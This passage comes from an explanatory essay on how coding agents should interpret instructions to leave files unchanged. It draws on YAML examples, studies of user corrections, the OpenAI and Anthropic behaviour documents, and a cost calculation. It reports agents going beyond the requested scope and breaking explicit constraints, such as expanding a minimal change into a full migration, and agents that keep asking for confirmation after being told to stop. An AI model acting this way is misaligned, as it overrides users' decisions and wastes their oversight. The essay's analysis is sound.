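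In a project with a formatter, a file may be unformatted because somebody deliberately put it on the formatter's list of files to skip. An agent should check that list before formatting the file, and even if the file isn't listed, it should put the formatting in a separate commit.

Another argument for flexibility is that some tasks are impossible without changing protected text. Consider again the file in which worker's limits are an alias for web's:

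```yaml
web:
  limits: &shared {cpu: 2, memory: 4}
worker:
  limits: *shared
```

A user asks the agent to raise the memory for web to 8 and leave worker alone. Worker gets its limits from web through the alias `*shared`, so changing the 4 to an 8 would raise worker's memory too. To keep worker at 4, the agent can replace `*shared` with a copy of the old limits, which changes the text under worker. It could instead move the shared limits to a new heading, but the service might reject a heading it doesn't recognize.

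The user almost certainly means worker's memory, and may not know that the two parts share anything. Preserving the text here would defeat the purpose of the instruction. In service.yaml, however, no other line depends on replicas, so this argument doesn't justify changing the rest of that file.

Finally, too much caution can leave a file worse than it needs to be. The licence warning in service.yaml is above version, although it concerns replicas. Moving it down two lines would make it harder to miss. In another file, the requested change might make a comment false:

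```yaml
replicas: 5  # one for each office
```

If the agent changes the 5 to a 4 and leaves the comment, the next reader will think there are four offices. If it deletes the comment, it may hide a mistake, because the user might have forgotten the fifth office. The agent can avoid both problems by leaving the comment and telling the user that it no longer matches. It can handle the licence warning the same way. Reporting a problem gives the user most of the benefit of fixing it, without the agent making a change the user didn't permit.

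### What studies of user corrections found

Unrequested changes are a common reason for users to step in. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about their work with coding agents. They recruited the developers mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform and didn't try to get a representative sample. Respondents could choose several reasons for intervening:

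| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

These figures are shares of developers, so they don't show how often agents make unrequested changes. A developer who stepped in once and one who does so every day could have chosen the same answer.

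The survey supports asking in some situations. 57% of respondents wanted an agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Among developers who had intervened because an agent changed too much, 59% wanted a pause when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of the others.

However, the same developers often didn't look closely at what they approved. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands and changing production configurations, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer who reads every line of a diff may still click "approve"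 without thinking when an agent asks to edit a protected file.

Developers who inspected diffs were an exception, as they less often gave approval without close review for four of the seven types, including changes to production configurations. The survey can't show that the diffs caused the extra care, since careful people may both inspect diffs and review requests closely. But the result is a reason for an agent to show the exact change when it asks for permission, so that the user has something specific to check.

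Records of real conversations provide evidence about what users object to. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. A language model searched each session for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained, and a second pass discarded those that the conversation didn't support. Two experts checked 200 of the 16,118 remaining episodes and judged about 93% genuine.

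The most common problem was that the agent violated an explicit constraint, which happened in 38% of the episodes. One developer asked for a minimal database change so that one column could be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Agents misread what the developer wanted in 27% of the episodes and went beyond the stated scope in 10%. An episode could belong to more than one category. When agents exceeded the scope, they often treated a question as permission to edit code, or a narrow task as permission to add things around it.

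The study counts complaints, so it can't show how often agents obey constraints, and the 38% figure doesn't mean that agents disobey 38% of them. Suppose developers give agents 100 constraints, the agents break two, and nobody complains about anything else. Constraint violations would then make up 100% of the episodes, although the agents obeyed 98% of the constraints.

The study also misses objections that developers didn't express in the conversation. A developer may delete an unwanted blank line without mentioning it, or may not notice it. Unrequested formatting may be especially likely to go unreported because it is easy to undo and often seems too trivial to mention.

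Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of the constraint violations to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. In those cases, clearer wording might not have helped much. But in 44% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer's intent, the request had left out something important, and a more precise request might have prevented the problem. Complaints per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but constraint violations made up a growing share of them. The mix of tools and users changed too, so the trend may not be entirely due to the agents.

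Some developers had told agents to stop asking for confirmation, but the agents kept asking. An agent that asks permission for every small improvement can therefore break one instruction while trying to follow another.

Two other projects have categories that would cover unrequested formatting. *Wink* (2026) reviews agent runs that users had marked with "Dislike". Its "Unrequested Changes" category includes edits outside the scope of the request and edits to unrelated files. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions that supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data, divides users' objections into corrections, rejections of the agent's work, and reports that something is broken. Undoing a reformatting would count as a rejection, but the category doesn't record whether the user was protecting a hash, a small diff or another team's file.

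Figures from this kind of collection also depend heavily on whose sessions it includes. Tang and colleagues cite an early finding from the SWE-chat data that users object in 41% of turns. Between April and September 2026, the collection grew from 205 projects to 707, and the share of sessions from Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. The 41% figure may no longer hold for the larger collection.

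None of these studies asked users which of the three readings they intend. The survey's answer about "files it should not touch" doesn't specify whether new spacing counts as touching a file. Tang and colleagues left users' preferences out of their analysis because conversation logs can't reliably reveal them. When researchers ask a model to keep the original code, they measure how the model responds, not what a user would have meant by the same words.

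A direct study would be simple to design. Researchers could give participants a reason for protecting service.yaml, such as an audit or a tired reviewer, and have them tell an agent to leave the rest alone. They would then see finished edits that add a blank line, reorder keys or rename a setting, and say which ones broke the instruction. Varying the reason would show how much it affects their answers.

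### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

When there is no direct evidence about users, an agent's default depends partly on what its developer trained it to do. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document about how their models should behave. Both companies say their models don't always behave that way.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) requires an agent to act within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope covers what the agent may try to achieve, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The agent must stay within this scope even when exceeding it looks better for the user. If a wider scope would give a much better result, the agent should tell the user and seek approval.

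For service.yaml, this comes close to the strict reading. The user asked for one new value and ruled out any other change, so the agent may suggest aligning the values but may not do it. OpenAI allows a product's design, as well as the conversation, to establish the scope, and gives the example of a coding assistant with understood boundaries on what it may modify. If a user has turned on format-on-save, formatting could be part of the scope even if nobody mentions it.

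A separate section covers side effects. The agent should minimize them, especially those that are hard to reverse, and tailor each action narrowly to its objective. The examples include spending money, sending emails and deleting files, but not reformatting, which is usually easy to undo if the old version still exists. An extra blank line might count as a very small problem under this section alone. The rule about scope is stricter because it applies regardless of how much harm the action does.

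OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date both sections to September 2025 and list later revisions of the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries of those revisions mention no change to either section, but they also refer to unspecified minor edits. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the general aim as having the model fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

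*Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, relies more on judgement. Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For instance, a user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want major changes to its content. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, an agent that notices the misplaced licence warning should mention it and leave it where it is.

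Anthropic also wants Claude to respect standards that users might not think to state, and gives the example that a user probably wants Claude to continue in the same programming language. A file's existing layout could be another such standard, since a person who has always used double quotation marks may never think to ask for them. But the document doesn't discuss layout, and in a project with an automatic formatter, the unstated standard might be to run the formatter.

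Both companies warn against asking too often. OpenAI notes that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions can lead users to approve everything automatically, which fits the survey's findings. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as an annoying behaviour.

The documents also affect how an agent should treat a warning in the file itself. Suppose logging.yaml begins with the comment "Security team only, do not edit". The user didn't write this in the conversation, so neither company treats it as a command from the user. Anthropic wants Claude to take instructions inside a document into account as information. OpenAI's October 2025 revision sometimes allows a model to give such text implicit authority if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. In either case, the comment is good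 evidence that somebody would object to an edit.

Neither document has a rule for an agent that could improve a file's layout when the user hasn't mentioned layout. The case is much clearer when the user explicitly says "leave the rest alone", especially under OpenAI's rule about scope. Deciding the remaining cases requires estimating what could go wrong.

### When tidying is worth the risk

Suppose that tidying a file is worth 1 point if nobody depends on its exact bytes, and costs 20 points if somebody does. Let p be the probability that somebody does. The expected value of tidying is

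(1 − p) × 1 − p × 20 = 1 − 21p.

This is positive only if p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. For example, if an agent tidies 100 files and five of them have a checksum or a script that depends on the bytes, it gains 95 points from the others and loses 100 on those five. It does slightly more harm than good, even though 95% of its edits were improvements.

In general, if tidying is worth b and a broken expectation costs c, tidying pays only when

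p < b / (b + c).

With b = 1 and c = 200, the limit falls to about 0.5%. A value of c that high might be realistic if the edit stops a security update from installing. If the user doesn't care about tidiness, b is zero and tidying is never worthwhile.

The instruction itself should change the agent's estimate of p. Suppose exact bytes matter for 2% of files. Suppose also that users say "leave it alone" about half of those files, but about only 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 files, the bytes matter for 20, and users give the instruction for 10 of them. They also give it for 49 of the other 980. Once an agent has received the instruction, the probability that the bytes matter is therefore

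10 / (10 + 49) ≈ 17%.

Before the instruction, the probability that a file depended on its exact bytes was 2%, below the limit of 4.8%, so tidying had a positive expected value. After the instruction, the probability is well above the limit. An agent that reasons "most files don't depend on their bytes" is considering the wrong group of files, because users don't choose which files to protect at random.

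Asking can look like the obvious solution. Suppose a question costs the user 0.2 points of time and attention, and the user always gives the right answer. The agent tidies only when the bytes don't matter, so asking is worth

(1 − p) − 0.2 = 0.8 − p.

At 17%, that is 0.63, which is better than the zero points for leaving the file alone. But suppose the user approves half of all questions without reading them. In those cases the agent tidies whether or not the bytes matter, and the value of asking becomes

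0.5 × (1 − 21p) + 0.5 × (1 − p) − 0.2 = 0.8 − 11p.

At 17%, this is −1.07, so asking is now worse than doing nothing. Asking is the best choice only if p is between 2% and about 7%, compared with 1% to 80% with a careful user.

All of these numbers are invented, and the survey doesn't measure how often people approve a particular question without reading it. The calculation still shows why asking permission can be risky, since a user who approves a change without reading the question may end up with a broken system. The agent can avoid much of this risk by leaving the file as it is and mentioning the possible improvement in its final message, because a user who doesn't read that message misses only the tidying.

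### Three instructions that leave less to guess

A user can remove most of the ambiguity by stating what may change and how somebody will check it. For the strict reading, the user could write:

> In service.yaml, change the value of replicas from 5 to 4. Don't change any other byte of the file, and don't write to any other file. I will check that the new file is identical to the old one except for that character, and compare the hashes of all other files in the project with the ones I recorded before you started.

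"Leave it alone" can mean that a file's bytes must not change, which the user can check by comparing the file's hashes from before and after the agent's work. This reading suits an audit, a fragile setup or a user who wants a small diff. The check requires no knowledge of what the settings mean or which programs read them. Hashes won't show whether the agent re-saved the file with the same bytes, so if a monitor reacts to any write, the user should compare timestamps too.

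The content reading needs a list of what counts as layout:

> In service.yaml, change replicas from 5 to 4. You may also change blank lines, extra spaces and indentation width. Keep all other keys, values, quotation marks and comments in their current order. I will run our formatter on the old and new files and expect only the replicas line to differ. I will also load the unformatted versions of both files with the service's own parser and compare the values and their types.

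This resembles Leino's revised specification for a membership test, which allows changes to how a set is stored but requires its elements to stay the same. It would suit a legal department that is responsible for the value of `country` but doesn't care about spacing. The formatter could hide a change, so the user should load the original files and confirm that the formatter keeps comments.

For the behaviour reading, the user has to name the programs whose behaviour matters:

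> Run four copies of the service instead of five. You may reorder, rename or restructure the settings in service.yaml, and update the service and deploy.sh to match. No other program reads the file. Apart from the number of copies, both programs must behave as they do now. Keep the licence warning next to the setting for the number of copies. I will do a trial deployment, send last week's requests to the old and new versions, and compare their answers.

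This gives the agent enough freedom to migrate the schema, but the check covers only the requests that users sent last week. It also depends on the sentence "No other program reads the file". If the user isn't sure of that, the agent should search for other programs that read the file before it renames anything. If the search is inconclusive, the strict instruction is safer. The licence warning needs its own sentence because neither program reads it, so comparing their behaviour wouldn't show that it was missing.
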